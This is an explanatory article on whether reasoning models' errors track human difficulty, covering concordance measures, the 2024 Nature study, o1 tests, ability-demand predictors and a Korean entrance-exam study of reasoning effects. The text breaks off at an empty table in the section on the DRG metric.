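# Do the errors of reasoning models follow what people find difficult?

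## What it means for errors to follow human difficulty

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier chatbots mostly started their reply immediately. OpenAI made reasoning models popular with o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for them about four months later. By mid-2026, most language models were in effect reasoning models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

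Reasoning models solve problems that defeat most people, but they still make mistakes, so users have to decide which answers to check. With a human helper this is fairly easy. An accountant who can untangle a company merger can also add up a column of figures, so a sensible client checks the merger work more closely than the addition. The same habit works with a machine only if its errors follow human difficulty, meaning that they are more common on problems people find harder. Experiments can test whether they do, but the results are hard to interpret until we define "difficulty" and "follow".

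### How training produces long reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, in which the model produces sixteen attempts at each question. In mathematics, a simple rule compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. Attempts also earn a reward for putting the working and the answer in separately marked sections, but nobody grades the working itself.

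Training then gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right, and count only correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

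This scheme does not reward length, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by this method alone, wrote longer and longer traces as training went on. It increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried other routes. Its score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The checking probably increased because attempts with more of it reached right answers more often, so training reinforced the checking along with the answers.

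Under this formula, if all sixteen attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, each gets exactly the average reward for correctness, and the question doesn't push the model in either direction. The model is changed by the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, however easy or hard a person would find them. Human difficulty can still influence training, since people choose the questions. But the method isn't designed to leave the errors a person would expect, so if it does, that is a discovery about the models and not something their designers built in.

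Users can partly control how long a model reasons. A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that a setting allows or encourages, and it comes in two forms. In the first, the model learns in training to adjust the length of its trace to an effort label. Developers can penalise long traces heavily when the instructions call for low effort and lightly when they call for high effort. The second form is a cut-off at some number of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's guide for software developers, a trace may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and a response that hits its cap may stop before any visible answer appears. OpenAI still charges for the reasoning tokens, though it shows users at most a summary of the trace. A high effort setting does not guarantee a long trace. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, effort on the company's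 models runs from "low" to "max", and at every level the model may answer some requests without a trace.

The reasoning budget can greatly change how many questions a model gets wrong. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. With reasoning off and an instruction to state only the answer, it got 8.8% right. With reasoning still off but working allowed in the reply, it got 15.0%. At low reasoning effort it got 73.7% with an average of 1,916 tokens, at medium 90.0% with 3,933, and at high 93.2% with 6,587. Going from medium to high used two-thirds more tokens and added about three points. A claim about GPT-5.1's errors therefore means very little without the setting, because the model fails about four times as many questions at low effort as at high.

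### Judged hard, often failed, slow to do

A problem can be difficult for people in at least three senses: they judge it hard when they look at it, they often get it wrong when they try it, or they need a long time to do it. The first is perceived difficulty, while error rate and time measure how hard the problem is in practice.

The three usually go together, which is why people use one word for all of them. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports on people solving 75 visual puzzles by inferring a rule from examples. First-attempt success rates ranged from 12.3% on the hardest puzzle to 98.4% on the easiest. People also spent longer studying the harder puzzles before they began, and difficulty and deliberation time had a correlation of 0.69. That is strong by the standards of psychology, but it means that difficulty accounts for about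 half of the variation in time between puzzles (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

Long multiplication is hard by some measures of human difficulty and easy by others. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand is slow, because it takes 64 small products and a good deal of adding up. It requires almost no insight, since anyone who has finished primary school knows what to do at each step. The error rate depends on how careful the person is. If someone slips on one product in a hundred, nearly half of all such multiplications will contain at least one slip, but a second pass will catch most of them.

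Trick questions look easy and take seconds to answer, but many people get them wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Obscure factual questions can also be hard without taking long, because a person who does not know the name of a distant town can tell immediately and gains nothing by thinking longer. Response time can be misleading even on ordinary tests. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) reviews earlier research in which response time rises on average with a question's difficulty and right answers tend to come faster than wrong ones. It adds that students with little at stake are likely to give up on a hard question and guess, so a very hard question can get a quick response.

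Researchers who care about the distinction collect the measures separately. In *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019), one group of adults rated from photographs how difficult structures of wooden blocks would be to build, another estimated how long building them would take, and a third was timed building them. Studies of AI models seldom have all three measures for the same problems. Some use people's exam error rates and others use the time skilled people need to complete a task, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether models fail where people do because they measured human difficulty differently.

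A user who must decide in advance whether to rely on a model has to go by how difficult a problem seems, because they don't have human error rates to consult. Those error rates are a good proxy for perceived difficulty only to the extent that people know what they find hard. A model whose failures matched human error rates perfectly would still surprise its users on problems that look easier than they are.

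For now, people have to judge a question's difficulty themselves, because models estimate it poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than twenty models how hard students would find questions from medical licensing, English reading and American college admission tests. They gave the models the correct answers and compared the estimates with difficulty ratings from real test-takers. The models' rankings correlated only weakly with the students' results, at 0.28 on average and 0.34 for GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the set. The models were also close to chance at predicting which questions they would themselves get wrong.

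### Two models with the same score

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model errs more often as problems get harder for people. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, popularised the term. Under the paper's strict definition, a model has perfect concordance if it succeeds on every problem up to some level of difficulty and fails on every problem beyond it. A low-error region is a range of problems that people can recognise as easy and on which the model almost never errs. A region without errors is useful only to people who can tell whether a given question falls inside it.

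Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, reveals neither property. Take ten questions in order of the percentage of people who get them wrong, and two models that each fail three. (Park and colleagues illustrate the point with a similar pair.)

| Human error rate | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
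| Model B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

Both models score 70%. Suppose a cautious user trusts the model on the five easiest questions and checks the other five by hand. With model A, all five trusted answers are right, but with model B three of them are wrong, and the checking is wasted because B got all the harder questions right. This user would do better to trust all of B's answers, since only three in ten are wrong.

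Model B's failures are regular enough that someone who had studied it closely could predict them as well as model A's. But a person who hasn't studied B can't predict them from a sense of what is hard. That second kind of prediction is the one that matters here, because few users will ever study a particular model closely, and a new model may well replace it before they finish.

### Slope and correlation

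The pattern is never so clean in real data, so researchers summarise it with a number, commonly a slope or a correlation. Both describe a plot of the model's error rate on each question against the human error rate, with the best straight line drawn through the points. The slope is the number of percentage points by which the model's error rate rises for each percentage point of human error. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow the line, regardless of how steep it is.

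Consider a model whose error rate is always a quarter of the human rate. Where 20% of people fail, it fails 5% of the time, and where 80% fail, it fails 20%. The slope is 0.25 and the correlation is a perfect 1. Improve the model until its error rate is always a fortieth of the human rate, and the slope drops to 0.025 while the correlation stays where it was. The two are tied together by a simple identity:

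slope = correlation × (spread of the model's error rates ÷ spread of the human error rates)

A shallow slope can therefore come from a model that rarely errs or from one that errs often but regardless of difficulty, such as a model that fails 30% of the time on every question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a slope of only 0.01 on the Korean exam questions, but its accuracy was 98%, so it made too few errors to produce a steep slope. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the model's overall error rate as well as the slope.

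Correlation is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show whether a model has a sharp boundary between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. The quarter-rate model has a perfect correlation but no sharp boundary. It would err about 6% of the time on the five easiest questions in the table and about 19% on the five hardest, so a user who ranked the risks correctly would still get some wrong answers on the "safe" half. Model A has a perfectly sharp boundary but a correlation of only 0.80, because its answers jump from right to wrong while human error climbs steadily. This is why Zhou and colleagues warn that concordance in their sense "is not the same as correlation".

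The correlation between human difficulty and model errors is usually far from perfect, so models can still fail in ways that look absurd. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit spelling constraints. Human difficulty left 60–80% of the variation in the models' performance unexplained, and the models very often missed words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa".

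Both measures also become noisy when errors are few, a growing problem as models improve. Suppose a model gets just one of the ten questions wrong. The correlation is 0.52 and the slope 0.55 if that question is the hardest, but −0.52 and −0.55 if it is the easiest. One answer therefore determines whether the model's errors appear to follow human difficulty or run against it. With one error and one attempt at each question, 0.52 is also the highest correlation possible, so a modest correlation at high accuracy may reflect this limit more than the model's behavior. Longer tests and repeated attempts help, but at 98% accuracy even the 339 Korean questions yield only about seven wrong answers.

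A model's failure rate is thus separate from how well a person could have predicted where it fails, and a change that improves one may worsen the other. Suppose model A reasons for longer and now solves two of its three hard questions, but abandons the right answer to the second-easiest. Its score rises from 70% to 80%, but the cautious user now finds one error among the five trusted answers, where before there were none. We should therefore ask of every experiment with extended reasoning whether the extra reasoning makes failures rarer and whether it makes them more predictable.

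## The 2024 Nature study and the first tests of o1

The best-known measurements of difficulty concordance come from models that answered without extended reasoning, so they are a baseline for judging o1 and its successors. In their *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The newest included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The paper came out in September 2024, less than two weeks after o1-preview, the first public version of o1.

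The researchers studied how two ways that developers had been improving models affected the models' errors. The first was making models larger and training them on more text. The second was tuning them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Eighteen of the 32 models formed nine matched pairs of one tuned and one untuned model, which helped the researchers separate the effects of tuning and size.

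### Five tasks and a scale of expected failure

| Task | Questions | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the largest city within some distance of another | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
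| Transforms | 730 | Edit or reformat information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Length of the text and amount of editing |

The science questions came with human ratings, but for the other tasks the researchers needed a measure of difficulty that a computer could calculate from the question. They recruited online participants, mostly non-experts, and recorded how hard the participants expected questions to be and how hard the questions turned out to be. For each task, they chose the measure that best matched the participants' expectations. They then converted it to a scale of perceived difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants would expect to fail.

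The scale is rough, though. For anagrams it counts only the letters, so "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) 97. The researchers note that rare words also make anagrams harder, but a short anagram of an obscure word still counts as easy. Some questions near the bottom of the scale aren't trivial, either. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 takes a single carry and scores 35. So some of the "easy" questions that models fail in this study are ones that plenty of people would get wrong.

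Each model received every question in fifteen wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Software sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant, with the last category covering refusals, evasions and irrelevant text. Separating avoidant answers from incorrect ones matters because a user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere but may not notice a plausible wrong answer.

### Errors that rise with difficulty but start high

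All the models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty increased. The correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition, so people's expectations were a useful guide to which questions the models were more likely to get wrong.

But the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 did much better in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. On the other tasks, the GPT models weren't almost perfect at any range of difficulty, and they sometimes failed even on very simple anagrams, city questions and transforms. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

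Errors can follow difficulty closely without leaving a low-error region, because the correlation measures how the error rate changes with difficulty, not how low it is on the easiest questions. Suppose a model gets 20% of the easiest questions wrong and its error rate rises steadily to 90% on the hardest. The correlation with difficulty is 1, yet someone who asks ten of the easiest questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

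Now suppose the developer improves this model so that it fails on only 45% of the hardest questions, but still fails on 20% of the easiest. Its overall accuracy goes up a lot, but a user who keeps to easy questions gains nothing. Its error rate also rises less steeply with difficulty, which usually means lower concordance. Similarly, the tuned models in the study were correct more often than the untuned ones, but their successes and failures matched human difficulty less well.

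Tuning also made models much less likely to avoid a question. The early models often produced text that nobody could mistake for an answer, and tuned models replaced much of it with plausible wrong answers. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance is most useful on hard questions, but it seldom rose with difficulty, and rarely faster than errors did. The models therefore also lacked a safe region at the hard end of the scale, where they would decline everything they couldn't do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this, since tuning usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain.

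Tuned models depended less on wording than untuned ones, but wording still affected their answers at every level of difficulty. In one example from the paper, a model fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". Some wordings reduced errors on hard questions and increased them on easy ones, so someone who picks a wording because it works on hard questions could get more errors on easy ones without noticing.

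### How often people accepted wrong answers

Errors do less harm if the user catches them. In a second human study, participants marked answers from the models as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong and the user accepts a quarter of those wrong answers, 7.5% of all the answers are errors that the user believes.

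Checking worked best where it took little effort. A person can easily compare the letters of "quoting" with those of "ngiotuq", and for a wide range of anagrams the model rarely made an error that the person then missed. The same was true of easy additions. In the other three tasks, the risk of such a missed error was not low even for easy questions.

People also accepted many wrong answers to hard questions, even though they could recognise that the questions were hard. This is a problem for the cautious user described in the previous section, who relies on the easy answers and checks the hard ones. Even if a model's errors all fell on hard questions, it would mislead users who can't tell when those answers are wrong. An expert would presumably do better, since a chemist can check a reaction that most of these participants could only guess at.

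### Hand-picked failures from o1

These results don't settle what happens when a model reasons at length. Zhou and colleagues said that such models "may show different dynamics", and there were good reasons to think so. Most of the models in the study were limited to 72 tokens, or about fifty words, per anagram, which left little room to try arrangements and check them. A reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on the same puzzle.

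Alongside the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues released an online document of examples from newer models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller version. They paired hard questions that a model got right with much simpler ones from the same task that it got wrong. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it unscrambled "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The mistake is easy to spot because "mummy" has three m's and the puzzle has only two. In another example, o1-mini solved a complicated question about a city but missed a simpler one whose answer was Oslo.

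The document also shows that, on questions from the hardest 1% of each task, the two o1 models often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds, and sometimes longer, before giving a wrong answer instead of saying that they couldn't solve the problem. A user might reasonably take a long wait as a sign of care, so a slow wrong answer could be more misleading than a quick one.

The "mummy" example shows that o1-preview can fail on a short, familiar word after solving a nineteen-letter one. But examples like this can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the researchers went looking for failures and chose which ones to show. If a model gets one short anagram in a thousand wrong, someone who tries a thousand of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. A screenshot of that failure would look the same as one from a model that fails on one in five, even though a user could safely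 ignore only the first model's errors.

The examples are also a poor basis for comparing o1 with the older models. The researchers used o1 through its ordinary chat page, whereas the main study ran every question in fifteen wordings under fixed settings. A model may answer the same question differently on another try, so one screenshot doesn't show whether it would fail again. To find out whether o1 had a low-error region, someone would have to give it a large, unselected set of easy questions and count the mistakes.

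### Why an improbable answer is harder for o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested o1-preview systematically but looked for a different pattern. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it, which is how language models get most of their early training. A model trained this way learns which strings of words are probable. In earlier work, the researchers argued that this training would affect even tasks that seem unrelated to prediction, and found that older models did better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text.

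A shift cipher encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". To decode it, you move each letter back the same number of places. The procedure is the same for every message, so a program that followed it would do equally well on an ordinary sentence and on a very strange one. But o1-preview got 92% right when the decoded messages were the most probable, and only 47% when they were the least probable.

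The researchers found the same tendency in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. In all four tasks, o1-preview also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable, which is where it had more trouble. On the ciphers, the extra tokens weren't enough to close the gap between probable and improbable answers.

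How common the task was also made a difference, but a smaller one. A shift of 13 is much more common on the internet than a shift of 12. When the hidden message was probable, o1-preview handled both shifts about equally well, but on less probable messages it did better with a shift of 13. Similarly, o1-preview at first sorted words equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but it did substantially better at alphabetical order when the researchers made the lists harder by using only words that began with "i".

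Token counts sometimes showed a difference in difficulty that was barely visible in accuracy. o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second version. The rarer task was in some sense harder for the model, though the extra reasoning was enough to handle it.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning doesn't remove the effect. First, the reasoning trace is also generated text, so the model's bias towards probable words can introduce a mistake at any step. Second, if the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may be more likely to select one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 for outsiders to tell which matters more. o1-preview was much better than earlier models on many of these tasks, especially the rare variants,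 so training for reasoning had made failures less common, but those that remained still followed the same pattern.

This source of difficulty is very hard for users to notice. A person who decodes a cipher with a table of letters looks up each letter, so a strange message takes as many lookups as an ordinary one of the same length. Strange messages may be a little harder for people too, because familiar phrases help them guess ahead and notice slips. But few people would expect a strange message to raise the error rate from 8% to 53%. And a user usually can't judge how probable the right answer is before seeing it.

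Users can sometimes tell when a mistake is more likely. Someone who asks a model to decode a list of part numbers knows that the result won't read like ordinary English, and could check it more carefully than a decoded letter. But a mistake caused by the model's tendency to produce probable text may look more natural than the correct answer, which makes it harder to catch by reading. Encoding the answer again and comparing it with the original coded text is safer.

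### Predicting success from what a question demands

The cipher results suggest that a single scale of difficulty is too crude to predict where a model will fail. Several researchers from the *Nature* study later developed a more detailed approach with new collaborators. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 test questions on eighteen separate demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and picking out relevant information. Each rating runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about someone's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

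Two of the eighteen scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. "Volume" increases with the time a competent person needs to read and complete the task, and "atypicality" with how unlikely the question is to have appeared before. Ten simple additions in one question require no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. The volume scale can therefore distinguish the long multiplication in the previous section from a problem that needs insight. Atypicality is closer to McCoy's point about rare tasks, although it concerns the question and not the probability of the answer.

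GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, rated the questions using written rubrics. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus, so they are probably close to what a careful person would give with the same rubrics.

The researchers then tested all the questions on fifteen models, including o1-mini, o1 and four small reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by "distillation", or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. For each model, they trained a separate statistical predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the eighteen ratings and a figure for how hard the answer was to guess. They tested each predictor on questions that weren't in its training data.

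The researchers scored the predictors with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The last column of the table gives the score on whole tasks that the researchers left out of the predictor's training.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
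|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | No | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o | No | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | Yes | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | Yes | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77.0% | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| o1 | Yes | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 |

The errors of o1 were far from random. On familiar tasks, the predictor ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, and its estimated chances of success were off by only about one percentage point on average. o1 made little more than half as many errors as GPT-4o, but it was somewhat less predictable.

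Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is partly because the test had too few very hard questions. If a strong model can handle almost everything in the test, the difficulty ratings can't do much to separate its successes from its failures. o1 might look more predictable on a test with more very hard questions. This explanation is plausible for o1, but it can't easily explain the 14B distilled model, which got about as many questions wrong as LLaMA 405B and was still less predictable. That comparison is also imperfect, because the LLaMA model is nearly thirty times larger and the two come from different developers. So the table suggests that training for reasoning makes errors less predictable, but doesn't establish it.

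The ratings help explain what extended reasoning improves. The reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. More surprisingly, they were also better at questions about what other people think, though only about 300 questions tested this. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, so a small distilled model can solve a tricky logic problem but miss a simple factual question. A user who knew this could predict some failures that would seem absurd if difficulty were measured on a single scale.

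Still, the predictors' success doesn't show that users could do the same, because each predictor learned from thousands of its own model's results, while most users have only the question in front of them. Users could benefit if a developer ran such a predictor in the background and used it to decline questions the model would probably get wrong, or to pass them to another model. The researchers propose both uses.

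That would work best on questions similar to those the predictor had learned from. In the hardest trial, the researchers left entire benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) out of the predictors' training data, then tested the predictors on them. AUROC generally fell more for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, than for the others, by 0.01 to 0.06. Even the largest of these falls would leave the score for o1 at about 0.74, well above chance.

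## A national mathematics exam as a measure of human difficulty

The difficulty scales in the previous section were estimates. South Korea's college entrance exam provides a firmer measure, because hundreds of thousands of students sit it each year and official figures show the percentage who answered incorrectly for many of the mathematics questions. Park and colleagues built their *KCSAT-ML* dataset on these figures and gave the questions to 34 families of models. They ran most families both with and without extended reasoning, so we can see how reasoning changes which questions a model fails.

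### The questions and the scores

The dataset has 664 questions from the 2014 to 2025 exams. The researchers based their analysis on the 339 with official error rates. They called a question easy if no more than half of the students failed it, and hard if more than three-quarters did. The accuracies below are averages over the model families they ran both ways.

| Tier | Students who failed | Questions | Model accuracy, reasoning off | Model accuracy, reasoning on |
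|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard | 76–100% | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.1 rose from 8.8% in the answer-only condition to 93.2% at the highest reasoning setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 13.3% to 87.6%. Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model from Alibaba, went from 1.2% to 18.3%.

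The label "easy" covers even questions that nearly half of the students failed. The 325 questions without official error rates mostly come early in the exam, and the researchers treat them as "very easy". They include all 68 questions worth only two points. The analysis can therefore show whether models fail more often as questions go from moderately hard to very hard, but it provides little evidence on whether models make few errors on the simplest questions.

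### How well human error rates predict model accuracy

For each question, Park and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the models and compared it with the percentage of students who failed. Without extended reasoning, the human error rate accounted for 27% of the variation in accuracy between questions (R² = 0.27, a correlation of −0.52). With extended reasoning, it accounted for 18% (a correlation of about −0.42). Models therefore tended to fail where students failed, but the relationship was loose, and it was weaker with extended reasoning.

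The link is probably even weaker for a single model. One model may have trouble with a particular diagram and another with a particular phrase. Averaging over many models smooths out these differences, but a user has only one model's answer.

The points examiners assigned to each question were a worse guide, accounting for 15% of the variation without reasoning and 5% with it. That may be partly because the questions have only two point values. More than three-quarters of the 339 questions are worth four points, and the rest are worth three.

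The researchers also combined five features that can be known before any model tries a question: the human error rate, the points, the branch of the exam, the length of the text and whether there was a figure. Together they accounted for 44% of the variation without reasoning and 42% with it. Leaving out the human error rate weakened the prediction more than leaving out any other feature, by 11 percentage points with reasoning and 8 without. So the human error rate still carries information about reasoning models that the other features don't.

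The length of the models' output was a better predictor than any of the five, accounting for 56% of the variation with reasoning on. But it can't help a user decide whether to ask a model, because nobody knows the length until the model has answered.

Li and colleagues found a similarly loose link on the four tests mentioned earlier. They treated 21 models as a class of students and calculated how hard each question was for them. The correlation with difficulty for real students was 0.39 for the mathematics questions on the SAT, an American college admission test. It was about 0.3 for the SAT's reading and writing questions and for a Cambridge test of English reading, and only 0.13 for the American medical licensing exam.

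Much of the mismatch came from questions that were hard for students and easy for models. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Questions that were easy for students and hard for models were very rare. Most models failed the same question in only zero to 1.3% of the easiest third, depending on the test.

This is reassuring, but an individual model may still be unreliable on easy questions. If each of the 21 models failed a different 4% of the easy questions, every model would have a real problem, yet no more than one model would get any given question wrong. To find such failures, we have to examine each model separately.

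### Three patterns of slope and intercept

Park and colleagues fitted a line to each model's errors, as described in the first section, and reported its slope and intercept. The intercept is the error rate the line predicts for a question that no student failed. A model that failed every question exactly as often as the students did would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

They describe three patterns:

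- **No reasoning.** Weak models that answer immediately fail almost everywhere, so the line is high and fairly flat. A small model from the Korean company Naver had a slope of 0.25.
- **Human-aligned.** The slope is close to 1 and the intercept is positive, so the model finds the same questions hard as students do but fails somewhat more often.
- **Below-cohort.** The slope is below 0.4 and the intercept is negative. The model fails less often than students at every level of difficulty, and its error rate rises only slowly.

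Extended reasoning raised the slope for weak models and lowered it for strong ones. The slope for Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 0.44 to 0.88, which put it in the human-aligned group. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were already in that group without reasoning. With reasoning, the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.81 to 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The slope of 0.01 mentioned earlier for Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes with an intercept of −3.8, so the line predicts an impossible negative error rate even for a question that every student failed. The line for GPT-5.1 without reasoning predicts an error rate of only 87% on such a question, but the model's average error rate when giving only the answer was 91%. A line fitted in the usual way always passes through the average, so at least some of these figures must come from a different calculation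 or contain a mistake. The intercepts are unreliable, and the slopes may be too.

### How much of the flattening is arithmetic

Even if the slopes are right, part of the flattening reflects how rarely the strongest models err. At 93.2%, GPT-5.1 gets about 23 of the 339 questions wrong. If all 23 were in the hard tier, and we place each question at the middle of its tier, the slope would be about 0.37. GPT-5.1 would therefore be in the below-cohort group even if its errors followed human difficulty about as closely as the three tiers allow. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with only seven errors, would have a slope of about 0.11 at most.

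But the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the low slopes. GPT-5.1's reported slope of 0.14 is well under half of 0.37. Claude Opus 4.5 makes about 42 errors. If they were all on hard questions, its slope would be 0.68, but its reported slope is 0.32. If these slopes are roughly right, both models' errors lean towards the hard questions, but many are on questions that most people would consider easier.

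The averages for the three tiers are a useful check because they don't depend on fitting a line. With reasoning, the average error rate fell from 54% to 17% on easy questions and from 75% to 41% on hard ones. Models were 1.4 times as likely to get a hard question wrong as an easy one without reasoning, and 2.4 times as likely with it. By this measure, knowing that a question is easy for people is more informative about the risk of error when the model reasons.

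That seems to conflict with the fall in R² from 0.27 to 0.18. Both results could hold if reasoning also widened the differences between questions in the same tier, making some hard questions easy for the models while others stayed too hard. The two calculations also pool the models differently. Either way, easy questions are not a low-error region when the average error rate on them is 17%, although some of those errors come from very weak models.

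### Answers that reasoning spoiled and rescued

These averages are net figures. With extended reasoning, a model can miss some questions it got right without it, while correctly answering many more that it had missed. The researchers looked for such losses among 204 of the easier questions. They found 11 and 7 for two pairs of Qwen models, and 4 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which is between 2% and 5% of the questions.

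One example is a 2019 question that 38% of students failed and whose answer is 4. GPT-OSS-120B answered it correctly in 576 tokens when told to give only the answer. When allowed to work through the problem, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and was wrong in all five attempts, answering 16 or 4√13.

The repeated attempts matter because rerunning the same model typically shifted its score by about 1.4 percentage points, or five questions. Four spoiled answers in a single run could easily be chance, but five wrong answers in five attempts probably aren't.

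Longer reasoning may not have caused all of the losses. In each Qwen pair, the model that reasoned at length was a separately trained version of the one that didn't, so the two differed in more than the length of their reasoning. When the researchers used the same version in both runs and simply asked it to solve the problem in the second, the losses fell from 11 and 7 to 3 for each pair. Differences in training may therefore explain many of the original losses. But the drop could also reflect shorter reasoning, since a model merely asked to show its work tends to write less than one trained to reason.

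Turning up the reasoning setting spoils few answers compared with the gains, so it is still a good choice on average. But the spoiled answers are to questions where the cautious user described earlier would be inclined to trust the model.

The gains from reasoning are easier to see on the hardest questions. On a 2022 probability question that 96% of students failed, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "13" without any working, when the correct answer was 191. A reasoning model a quarter of its size got it right in all five attempts, using about 9,600 tokens each time. Across the 23 questions that at least 93% of students failed, the larger model solved none when it gave only an answer and nine when the researchers asked it to work through the problem. The smaller reasoning model also solved nine.

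Models also wrote more on questions that more students failed, with a correlation of 0.59 between token use and the human error rate. The next section compares token use with the time people take, which also tends to be longer on hard questions. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 33 points on hard questions, slightly less than the 37 points on both easy and medium ones, even though models used the most tokens on the hard questions.

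### What the DRG metric measures

Two models can reach the same score after reasoning has helped them on very different questions. To capture this, Park and colleagues introduced a metric called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, or DRG. It starts from what we can call the shortfall share, S. This is the share of questions in a tier on which the model's error rate is higher than the students', ignoring ties. DRG compares how much reasoning reduces this share in the hard and easy tiers:

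DRG = (S<sub>hard, off</sub> − S<sub>hard, on</sub>) − (S<sub>easy, off</sub> − S<sub>easy, on</sub>)

A positive DRG means that reasoning narrowed the gap with students more on hard questions than on easy ones. Two hypothetical models show that a high DRG isn't necessarily a sign that a model gets wrong what people get wrong, although the researchers also interpret it that way.

| | S hard, off | S hard, on | S easy, off | S easy, on | DRG |
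|---|---|---|---|---|---|
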